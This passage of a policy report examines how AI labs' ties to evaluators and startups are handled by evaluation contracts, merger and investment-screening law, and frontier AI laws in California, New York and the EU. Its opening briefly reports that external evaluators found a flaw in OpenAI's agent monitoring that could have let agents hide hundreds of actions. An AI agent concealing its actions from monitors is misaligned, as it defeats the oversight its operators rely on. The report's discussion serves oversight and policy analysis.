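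METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, had already tried stricter terms. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. The researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators did disclose that they had not checked OpenAI's fixes.

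| Evaluator and work | Money or support | Limits on publication | The evaluator's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, after the Foundation's grant | $17.2 million for Detection; labs commonly pay for model evaluations | None from the grant | Separate teams, leaders and budgets |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Reports refused requests; gives the full report to the Foundation's committee |
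| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Its general policy is to charge market rates | OpenAI can withhold sensitive information | Explains its limits publicly; pay never depends on findings |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI supplied the devices | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it without the evaluators disclosing this | Stated publicly that they had not checked the fixes |

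METR has more experience than most in negotiating such terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI developers shared internal models and private information with METR, and each approved which of its non-public details METR could disclose. METR will now assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The assessment's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

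Labs have legitimate reasons for some of these restrictions. An evaluator might take trade secrets to a competitor, and publishing a flaw before the lab fixes it could help attackers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. A fixed period, perhaps 30 or 90 days, would meet that need without letting OpenAI delay an embarrassing report indefinitely. Redactions are less worrying if the evaluator can say that material was removed and whether it changes the conclusion.

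Evaluators disagree about payment. Transluce is taking no fee for its pilot. Apollo Research normally asks for a fair market rate, because it wants evaluation to become an established, properly funded industry. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* says that Apollo refuses pay that depends on its findings, and any separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Apollo's approach resembles financial auditing, where companies pay their own auditors. But a listed company must have an audit, and regulators inspect the auditors. A lab that dislikes an AI evaluator can often choose another, so even unpaid evaluators have a reason to keep labs happy.

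Even a completely independent evaluator can miss the main problem if the lab allows too little time to find it. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, their researchers spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Evaluators that labs partly own

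Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a more unusual conflict of interest. It has worked on OpenAI's training runs, but Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, invested in it in 2025. The size of Anthropic's current stake is not public, and a small stake wouldn't give Anthropic a right to see OpenAI's data. But Anthropic could profit if Goodfire's work for OpenAI made Goodfire more valuable.

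The direction of any bias is hard to predict. Anthropic might benefit from a harsh report about OpenAI, while Goodfire might prefer a friendly one because it sells tools that OpenAI could buy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among the rules for the pilots. Goodfire's disclosure should name Anthropic, and its contract should prevent investors from seeing what its staff learn at OpenAI.

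Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. It will help OpenAI debug and align models during training, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. If Goodfire later assessed a model it had helped fix, it would partly be assessing its own work.

Red Queen Bio raises a similar question because of Helix Nano's earlier testing work with OpenAI. Apollo's rule would bar an evaluator from taking investment from a lab whose models it tests. Red Queen Bio presents itself as a developer of defences, so it has no obvious duty to follow that rule. But a regulator or journalist who wants an independent opinion on OpenAI's biological safeguards should consult someone other than Red Queen Bio.

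## Which deals merger and investment-screening law catches

A government may be able to stop a deal even when a lab's directors have properly approved it. Competition authorities can oppose deals that would reduce competition, and security officials can block ones that would give sensitive technology to people who might misuse it. But most ties between labs and startups never come before either, because the stake is small or nobody buys shares.

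### When a buyer must notify the US government

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large deal must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. The threshold rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million for deals closing on or after February 17, 2026, according to the law firm Bracewell.

The threshold applies to what the buyer will hold after the deal, not to the size of the funding round. If ten investors with no earlier stake in a startup each put $100 million into a $1 billion round, none would have to file. But an investor that already held voting shares worth $120 million would cross the threshold by buying another $20 million worth.

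A buyer must also count shares held by entities it controls. For a fund, control generally means a right to at least half of the profits. OpenAI therefore wouldn't normally count shares held by its first Startup Fund, whose money came from outside investors, but it probably would count shares held by a fund in which it was the only investor. Altman's personal shares wouldn't count towards OpenAI's total, because he doesn't control OpenAI in this sense.

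For stakes worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the size of the companies matters too. Roughly, one side needs sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. A new startup can fall short of the lower figure even while raising a huge sum, because the test uses its last regular accounts, which don't yet include the new money.

Companies that fail to file can face fines of up to $53,088 a day (the 2025 maximum), according to the law firm Hinckley Allen. Filings are confidential, so an outsider who finds no record of one can't conclude that the lab didn't file.

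### Passive stakes, SAFEs and credits

An investor doesn't have to file if it will hold 10% or less of a company's voting shares and is buying solely as an investment, however much the shares are worth. In an FTC example, an investor buys 6% of a company and later decides to buy another 7%. The exemption doesn't cover the second purchase, whatever the investor's intentions, because it takes the investor's stake past 10%.

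"Solely as an investment" means that the buyer does not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. When the FTC wrote the rules in 1978, it listed conduct that could contradict a claim to be passive, such as nominating a director, having one of the buyer's officers on the company's board, and competing with the company. FTC staff wrote in one letter that an officer of a company's subsidiary is presumed to intend to take part in the parent's decisions, though the officer can rebut this. In 2016, the investment firm ValueAct paid $11 million to settle allegations that it had claimed to be passive while trying to influence a merger.

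A lab that sells a product competing with the startup's would therefore have trouble using the exemption. This seldom matters in practice, because a stake worth $133.9 million or less does not require a filing, and a 10% stake exceeds that amount only if the startup is worth over $1.3 billion.

An investor can buy a non-voting security that later converts into voting shares without having to file at the time of purchase, but the conversion counts as a new acquisition. Lawyers generally treat a SAFE the same way. Before the next priced round, a lab with a large SAFE should therefore work out how much it will own, since it might have to file and wait before the SAFE converts. The $1.5 million in credits that OpenAI offered Y Combinator startups is far too small to raise this issue.

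Shares that never carry a vote for directors don't count as voting shares, so an investor can put in billions without crossing this threshold. A gift of credits doesn't cross it either, because it involves no purchase of shares. HeplerBroom's *New Federal Premerger Filing Thresholds Set* points out that the rules do cover some deals that don't look like takeovers, such as joint ventures, funding rounds and exclusive licences. A non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license the same technology to others, normally requires no filing.

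### The filing form

In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer merger notification form. Among other things, it required the parties to describe how they supplied each other and the buyer to disclose certain directors and officers with roles at related businesses. This information would help an official assess a lab that both invests in a startup and supplies it.

A federal court in Texas struck down the new form in February 2026, ruling that the FTC had exceeded its powers. On March 19 an appeals court refused to keep the form in force while the FTC appealed, according to Greenfield, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *What's Old Is New Again*. The old form therefore applies during the appeal, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained. Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* reported that after the ruling the FTC said it would still accept the longer form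 from companies that chose to use it. Few companies are likely to do the extra work.

### The test for harm to competition

The duty to report a deal is separate from the test for whether it harms competition. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits buying shares or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially or tend to create a monopoly. It applies to deals of any size, and the government can challenge a deal that nobody had to report, even years later.

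In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23% stake in General Motors that it had bought about 40 years earlier. Du Pont supplied paint and fabrics to General Motors, and the Court found that the stake had helped it win that business. An AI lab that sells models to a startup it partly owns is in a similar position. But General Motors made about half of the cars sold in the country. Even if a lab used its shares to keep one small biosecurity startup from buying a rival's model, the effect on the market for AI models would be tiny.

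Section 7 could matter if a lab bought stakes in most companies in a field and steered them all to its own models. A regulator would then need to look at the stakes together, because each might seem harmless alone.

### Shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time. Under the 2026 thresholds, it generally applies only if each company has more than $54,402,000 in capital and accumulated profits, and it doesn't apply if either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200.

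Altman can therefore run OpenAI and sit on the board of Merge Labs. Merge has raised enough money to meet the first condition, but it sells no products, so it has no competing sales. A lab executive who joined Red Queen Bio's board would probably be outside the rule too, because the company has raised only $36 million. If a startup grew and began to sell something the lab also sold, the executive would normally have a year to give up one position.

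Section 8 covers directors and officers but doesn't mention observers. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department argued, in Musk's case against OpenAI, that companies shouldn't be able to get around Section 8 by appointing an observer instead. Courts don't appear to have settled the point. Section 8 also doesn't cover a person who only owns shares in both companies, however large the holdings.

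### How Britain decides whether a partnership is a merger

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review deals that fall well short of a takeover. It recognises three levels of control over another company. The lowest is "material influence" over the company's commercial policy, the next is de facto control, which is the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest. A company that moves from one level to the next can create a new merger even if it buys no shares.

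The deal must also be big enough. When the CMA examined five AI partnerships in 2024 and early 2025, either the target generally needed British turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together needed at least a 25% share of some product or service in the country and the deal had to increase that share. The CMA usually has four months to act after a deal closes or becomes public.

The smallest of the five was Microsoft's purchase of €15 million in convertible bonds from Mistral, a French AI lab. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) calculates that the bonds would convert into less than 1% of the company's shares. Microsoft had no board seat or special veto. Mistral had promised to use Microsoft's cloud and sell its models there, but it got most of its computing power elsewhere and could sell through other companies. The CMA therefore found no material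 influence. It said a supply agreement could create such influence if it made the developer dependent on the supplier, for example through exclusivity.

Google owned a much larger stake in Anthropic, but it had only non-voting shares and no board seat. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google could advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had similar rights. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon, and most of its contact with Google was technical. The CMA again found no material influence. It had learned of Google's advisory rights only by chance in April 2024, during the inquiry into Amazon. The rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022.

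The CMA never decided how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic. Amazon had invested $4 billion, but Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA could find no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25%. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) ends with those two findings, so it is not evidence that Amazon lacked influence.

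The CMA took far longer to decide on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but it was too late for the CMA to review how it acquired that influence. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) therefore addresses only whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA had opened the inquiry after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and Microsoft helped him return. It found that Microsoft got less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and that OpenAI's staff and executives also played an important part in bringing him back. By 2025 OpenAI had found other investors and could get some of its computing power elsewhere. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence but not control, so there was no new merger. It added that this did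 not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

The CMA hadn't investigated in 2019 because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. Rules meant to catch early ties have a serious weakness, because a startup matters little when the lab first gains influence over it, and the deadline to investigate may pass before that changes.

The only partnership the CMA treated as a merger involved no purchase of the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Microsoft argued that it had merely hired people who were free to change jobs. But the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains that AI software quickly becomes obsolete without the people who develop it, so a team and its know-how can amount to a business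 on their own. The CMA counted ChatGPT towards Microsoft's share of chatbot use, which put Microsoft and Inflection's combined share above 25%. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had few users and rivals could easily copy its features.

Since January 2025 the turnover threshold has been £100 million. The CMA can also review a deal if one company alone has at least a third of a British market and more than £350 million in British turnover, as long as the other company has a link to the country. This second test could cover a large lab's deal with a startup that has no sales yet.

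The CMA has faced criticism from both sides. In *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, MLex called the dependency test so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 (2024) told the CMA that technology companies had structured their partnerships to avoid scrutiny. MLex has a point about uncertainty, since the OpenAI inquiry lasted 15 months. But a fixed percentage threshold would be easy to avoid, and the Inflection decision shows why it helps to look at what a company actually gets from a deal.

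### The European Union

For the European Commission to review a deal as a merger, the deal must give the buyer lasting control, which EU law calls "decisive influence" and which is a higher bar than material influence. The companies must also have enough turnover. In 2024, European regulators saw no need to formally investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it fell short of a takeover, Fortune (2024) reported.

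The European Commission thought Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for an ordinary review. Seven EU countries asked the Commission to examine it anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that countries can't refer deals to the Commission if they have no power to review those deals themselves. Some countries, such as Italy and Denmark, have laws that let them call in smaller deals for review, so a lab buying a small European startup still has to check each country's rules.

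### Deals that license the technology and hire the team

The United States is now examining deals like the one with Inflection more closely. At the end of 2025, Nvidia bought a non-exclusive licence from Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* gives reported values of about $17 billion and close to $20 billion. Groq's chief executive and most of its software engineers and hardware designers moved to Nvidia, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*. Groq didn't file the agreement for antitrust review.

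The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid that review, Stanciuc reported in September (*The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, 2026). It has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. People familiar with the inquiry told the New York Times that the department might fine Nvidia but probably wouldn't undo the deal, and might find no wrongdoing (*US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*, The Indian Express). Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, said in January that his agency was also examining such deals.

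Under American rules, officials must disregard any device that companies use to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. Nvidia says it didn't acquire Groq, which is still an independent business. Groq still sells cloud computing and said in August that it was raising $350 million, which supports Nvidia's position. But Nvidia took most of the people who could develop the next chip, and a similar transfer of staff mattered most to the CMA in the Inflection case.

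A fine would hardly deter a company of Nvidia's size. A full year of daily penalties at the 2025 maximum comes to about $19.4 million, or 0.1% of a $20 billion deal.

A lab could make the same kind of deal with a startup in a sensitive field such as biosecurity. If it hired nearly all of the startup's scientists and took a non-exclusive licence, the startup would still hold its dangerous findings but have few people left who knew how to protect them. Competition officials might investigate the hiring, but they would have no reason to examine the findings.

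### Security screening in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews deals for risks to national security. It can examine deals in which a foreign investor buys control of an American business. It can also examine smaller investments in companies that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to important non-public technical information, or a role in certain decisions. Critical technologies include many military items and the pathogens on the select-agent list.

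The law sets no minimum percentage for these smaller investments. A foreign company that bought 2% of a biodefence startup and got an observer seat might have to file, while an American lab that bought 20% and got the same seat would not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so CFIUS normally has no power over their investments in American startups. Foreign minority shareholders don't make a lab foreign unless they can control it.

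If a foreign fund invests in a round that a lab leads, CFIUS may still examine the fund's rights, and it can require changes to protect the startup's data from that fund. Those changes wouldn't ordinarily restrict what the lab can see.

### Security screening in Britain

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to all investors, including British ones. In 17 sensitive areas, a buyer needs the government's approval before its shares or votes in a company rise above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more. It also needs approval to gain enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution. A deal completed without the required approval has no legal effect. As with the American filing rules, the requirement generally applies to investors with convertible instruments when they convert.

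Artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and defence are on the list, but their legal definitions are narrower than the names suggest. The AI category in the original regulations covers work on advanced robotics, on cybersecurity, and on identifying or tracking people, objects or events. A startup that used AI only to write marketing copy would fall outside it. The defence category mainly covers companies that supply the British government, directly or as subcontractors. The government consulted on changes to the definitions in 2025, so the current text may differ.

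An investor taking a stake below 25% doesn't have to notify anyone, but ministers can call in the deal if it gives the investor material influence over the company. They can also call in purchases of assets, including licences. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. That month it also attached conditions, including protection of sensitive information, to the British private equity firm Epiris's purchase of Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services.

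If Red Queen Bio were British and OpenAI wanted a 30% stake, ministers could set security conditions before the deal closed. They couldn't normally do so under this Act if OpenAI only supplied the company with a model through an ordinary subscription.

### Three deals with numbers

OpenAI led Red Queen Bio's $15 million seed round in November 2025, when the American threshold for a merger filing was $126.4 million. Even if OpenAI had supplied the whole round, its stake would have been worth about an eighth of the threshold. If it had also supplied all of the $21 million that the startup raised later, it would have put in $36 million, and a stake valued at that amount would still have been far too small to require a filing.

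British investment screening could catch a $15 million deal. Suppose a British synthetic-biology startup sold $15 million of shares at a post-money valuation of $50 million. An investor that bought them all would own 30% of the startup and would need government approval first if the startup's work fell within the legal definition of synthetic biology. If a lab bought $10 million of the shares and others bought the rest, the lab would own 20% and wouldn't have to notify the government.

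Merge Labs announced a $252 million round in January 2026, when the filing threshold was still $126.4 million. OpenAI's share of the round is undisclosed, so the total doesn't show whether OpenAI had to file. If OpenAI held no earlier shares and bought on the same terms as everyone else, it would have needed to supply just over half of the money to cross the threshold. At the reported valuation of $850 million, including the new investment, that would have given it about 15% of the company.

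Even then, OpenAI might not have had to file. Merge was a new company, and if its last accounts before the round showed less than about $25 million in assets, it would probably have been too small for the rules to apply. A journalist checking whether OpenAI filed would need to ask how much it bought, whether the shares carried votes, and what assets Merge's accounts showed before the round.

Altman proposed that OpenAI invest $500 million in Helion, and OpenAI refused. The investment would have been above the $133.9 million threshold. Because it was below $535.5 million, the size of both companies would also have mattered, but OpenAI and Helion were almost certainly large enough.

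At a valuation of $35 billion, however, $500 million buys only 1.4% of the company, so OpenAI could have avoided filing if it was buying solely as an investment. OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing this while Altman chaired Helion's board, because the FTC lists having an officer of the buyer on the target's board as an example of conduct that can contradict a passive purpose. OpenAI would have had a better claim to the exemption after he left the board in March 2026, so his departure could have reduced the chance that competition officials would see the deal.

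If OpenAI had filed, officials would probably have looked at whether it could get electricity on terms its rivals couldn't match. The deal's price and Altman's personal gain would have been matters for OpenAI's directors and shareholders.

### Why these laws leave out safety

Competition officials consider whether a deal would raise prices, slow innovation or shut out rivals. CFIUS considers what a foreign investor could do with its access, and British ministers consider threats to national security from any investor. None of them is responsible for checking that a brain implant is safe or that a startup tests its models carefully. British ministers can intervene in a merger to preserve the country's ability to fight public health emergencies, but that power does not cover how safely the company works.

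There are good reasons for this limit. Competition authorities employ mostly lawyers and economists, who are poorly placed to judge a virus experiment. They also review a deal once, while a startup's research changes every month. A vague power to block deals on safety grounds could also be misused, and Judge Lin's ruling on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to be careful about creating more such powers.

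Share purchases are also a poor trigger for a safety review. Such a review would cover a startup that sold shares to OpenAI but never used its models, and would miss Fourth Eon, which uses GPT-Rosalind but in which OpenAI has no announced shareholding. It would also miss a startup that did dangerous work with a pension fund's money.

Officials never receive the contracts for most lab investments in startups, so having them check the contracts they do receive for safety problems, as some would suggest, would miss most of these deals. Lowering the filing threshold far enough to change that would bring in thousands of ordinary funding rounds, most of them for companies that will never handle anything dangerous.

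## What frontier AI laws and labs' safety frameworks require

Merger officials have no reason to check how a startup uses a lab's model. Frontier AI laws are more relevant because they deal with catastrophic harm, but they place duties on the company that develops a model and usually none on a startup that only uses it. Labs' own safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities the labs treat as dangerous and how they will respond, likewise apply mainly to the lab that develops the model.

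For someone judging a tie, four questions about each text matter most.

1. Who bears the duty?
2. Do affiliates or minority stakes count?
3. Does it cover a model that a lab gives to a partner before a public release, or without one?
4. Must the lab disclose its partnerships?

A law or safety framework that doesn't mention a case may still cover it through general wording, but one that expressly excludes the case doesn't cover it unless someone changes the text.

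### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, "together with its affiliates", in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

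Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, but it doesn't define control. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, thinks affiliates could include major investors. A majority owner is almost certainly an affiliate, while a lab that owns 6% of a startup and has no special rights almost certainly isn't.

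The affiliate test only adds up revenue, and doesn't pass a lab's duties on to the companies it owns. If OpenAI owned 60% of a startup that had trained its own frontier model, OpenAI's revenue would make the startup a large developer, however small its own sales. A startup that had only used OpenAI's models would have no duties under SB 53, even if OpenAI owned all of it.

SB 53 covers restricted access. It defines deploying a model as making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so giving access to a single startup counts, whether or not the startup pays. But the law excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A lab therefore deploys an unreleased model if it gives an antibody company access to design antibodies, but not if it gives the company access to look for the model's weaknesses. Many early-access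 programmes serve both purposes, because the lab wants feedback and the startup wants results, and the lab is the first to judge which purpose is the main one.

The lab has similar freedom with a version that refuses fewer requests. It must publish a new transparency report if it has "substantially modified" the model, but SB 53 lets the lab explain in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any general restrictions, but it doesn't have to name the partners who received the model.

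SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If hackers copied a restricted model from a partner's servers and nobody was hurt, neither company would normally have to report it under the law. The law wouldn't cover theft of the startup's own research either. When a lab reports an incident, the report is exempt from California's public records law, so other partners may never learn of it.

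SB 53 has two exceptions that affect labs' defence ties. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activity, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A lab that sells through a contractor such as Palantir may have no federal contract of its own, in which case it couldn't use the second exception.

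### New York's RAISE Act

New York copied most of California's definitions for its RAISE Act, including those of "frontier model", "affiliate" and "deploy". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

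The main differences are in enforcement. DIGIT, a new office inside the state's financial regulator, will run the system. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the office opened a registration portal on November 10. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. A large developer faces penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

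Incidents at a partner startup could be reported late or not at all. The startup's scientists may be the first to notice that a model has done something dangerous, but the Act doesn't require them to tell the state or the lab. The lab's reporting deadline doesn't start until the lab learns of the problem. The scientists could report it to DIGIT voluntarily, as any member of the public can.

The New York State Senate's published text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else may be responsible for a harm. That is fair, since a startup might ignore every warning. But the Act gives the startup no duties, so a lab could blame a company that DIGIT has no direct power over. Injured people can't sue under the Act, though other laws may let them.

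A startup doesn't come under the Act just by using a lab's model. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says the same of any business that buys AI, but advises companies that fine-tune models, by training them further on their own examples, to look more closely. New York and California count both the original training and later modifications when measuring whether a model is a frontier model, so a startup could end up with one after a tiny amount of extra training. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or plan to use, the required computing power. The most natural reading is that the lab's computing can't make a startup a frontier developer.

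The RAISE Act also requires each large developer to file a statement identifying its owners, which SB 53 does not. Under the version in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or has done so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only owners of 50% or more.

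OpenAI is still private, so its first statement should name its large shareholders. Anthropic has been public since November 2026, so its statement needn't name Amazon, whose stake may not exceed 12%. OpenAI's list will probably become much shorter when the company goes public.

These are all owners of the lab. The statute doesn't expressly require a list of the companies in which the lab has invested, so OpenAI could file an accurate statement without mentioning Red Queen Bio or Merge Labs. Its stake in a startup would appear in a filing only if the startup were also a large frontier developer and had to name OpenAI as an owner. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that file, but the section doesn't require it to publish their owners. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

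Illinois will have a similar law, SB 315, from the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the Illinois law adds independent audits of whether labs comply. An auditor might notice that a lab broke its own rules on giving models to partners, but only if the lab had written such rules.

### Providers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The definition has no revenue threshold and doesn't depend on shareholdings. Owning 40% of a startup does not by itself make a lab the provider of the startup's model, and the lab remains the provider of any model it supplies, whatever its stake.

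All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document their models, unless the models are free and open-source and don't pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

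Supplying a model to one partner is enough to place it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when a developer first makes the model available to a downstream company in the EU. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free. A lab that gave a French biosecurity startup free access to an unreleased model would therefore probably be covered.

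The guidelines go further than the American laws in one respect. Under them, a model can count as placed on the market even if the lab gives no one access to it, as long as the lab uses it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others. If a lab ran an unreleased model on its own computers and sold the resulting drug designs to a European startup, the Act could apply to that model.

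But the definition excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. It's unclear how far the research exemption would extend to a commercial product such as GPT-Rosalind.

Many of the specialised models that labs and startups build together may not count as general-purpose. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But they make an exception for a large model that can only transcribe speech, because its range of tasks is narrow. A model that turned brain recordings into text for Merge would look similar. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems might cover it as part of a medical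 device, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments published in July postponed many of those rules to 2027 and 2028.

A lab's contract can also move the provider's duties to the startup. Suppose an American lab supplies a model to an American startup and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If the startup builds the model into a product and sells it in Germany anyway, the startup counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. It would have to document a model whose training it knows little about. A founder planning to expand into the EU therefore has reason to check the supply contract for such a ban.

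The Act requires labs to give information to companies that build on their models, including what each model can do and where it falls short, but it doesn't require labs to publish a list of partners. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, labs must provide this information proactively. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives startups an equivalent right, although startups can read the public transparency reports.

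### The EU code of practice

Labs can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. The code's security section calls for a register of the devices and locations that hold copies of an unreleased model's weights. The register should include copies on a partner's servers.

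The code also defines incidents more broadly than the American laws do. A lab has five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, such as the theft of weights, even if no one is hurt. A lab must tell downstream companies how to report incidents to it. Like the Act, the code puts these duties on the provider and doesn't mention investments in startups.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The office expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a company could dispute the Commission's reading of any of these terms.

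### When fine-tuning makes a startup a provider

A startup that modifies a lab's model can become a provider itself. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Suppose a lab trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A third of that is 4 × 10^25.

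An antibody startup then fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own lab results. This takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about 1/17,000 of the threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the fine-tuning costs around $3,300. Reaching the threshold would cost about $56 million, more than Red Queen Bio has raised in total.

If the startup doesn't know how much computing the lab used and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The antibody startup would still be far below this. But a better-funded company that trained the model on two trillion tokens would use 4.8 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of roughly $7 million. That is above this threshold, but it would be below the usual one if the lab disclosed its training figures. A startup planning a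 large modification therefore has reason to ask the lab for the figure in writing.

| Amount of extra training | Operations | Original computing known | Original computing unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| 2 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^24 | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
| 20 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^25 | Above the threshold | Above the threshold |

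A startup that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too. The startup must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess the risks and meet the other systemic-risk duties. The Commission expects few companies to reach this point for now.

The guidelines also suggest that control of the weights may help decide whether the startup or the lab has modified the model. Startups often fine-tune through an API, which leaves the adapted model on the lab's computers. If the lab counts as the modifier, the adapted version is still part of the lab's original model, and the lab has to keep assessing its risks. That would be good for a small startup in a sensitive field, because the lab has far more experience testing models.

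Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about computing thresholds applies to fine-tuning too. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand documents about how a virus escapes antibodies could make it much more useful to an attacker while using almost no computing. The Commission calls its threshold only indicative, so it could decide that such a small change made a significant difference. But in its FAQ, the Commission tells companies that they become providers specifically when they cross the one-third line, and most startups will probably rely on that.

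### The American federal proposals

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI bills by early December 2026, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The bills wouldn't override stronger state laws.

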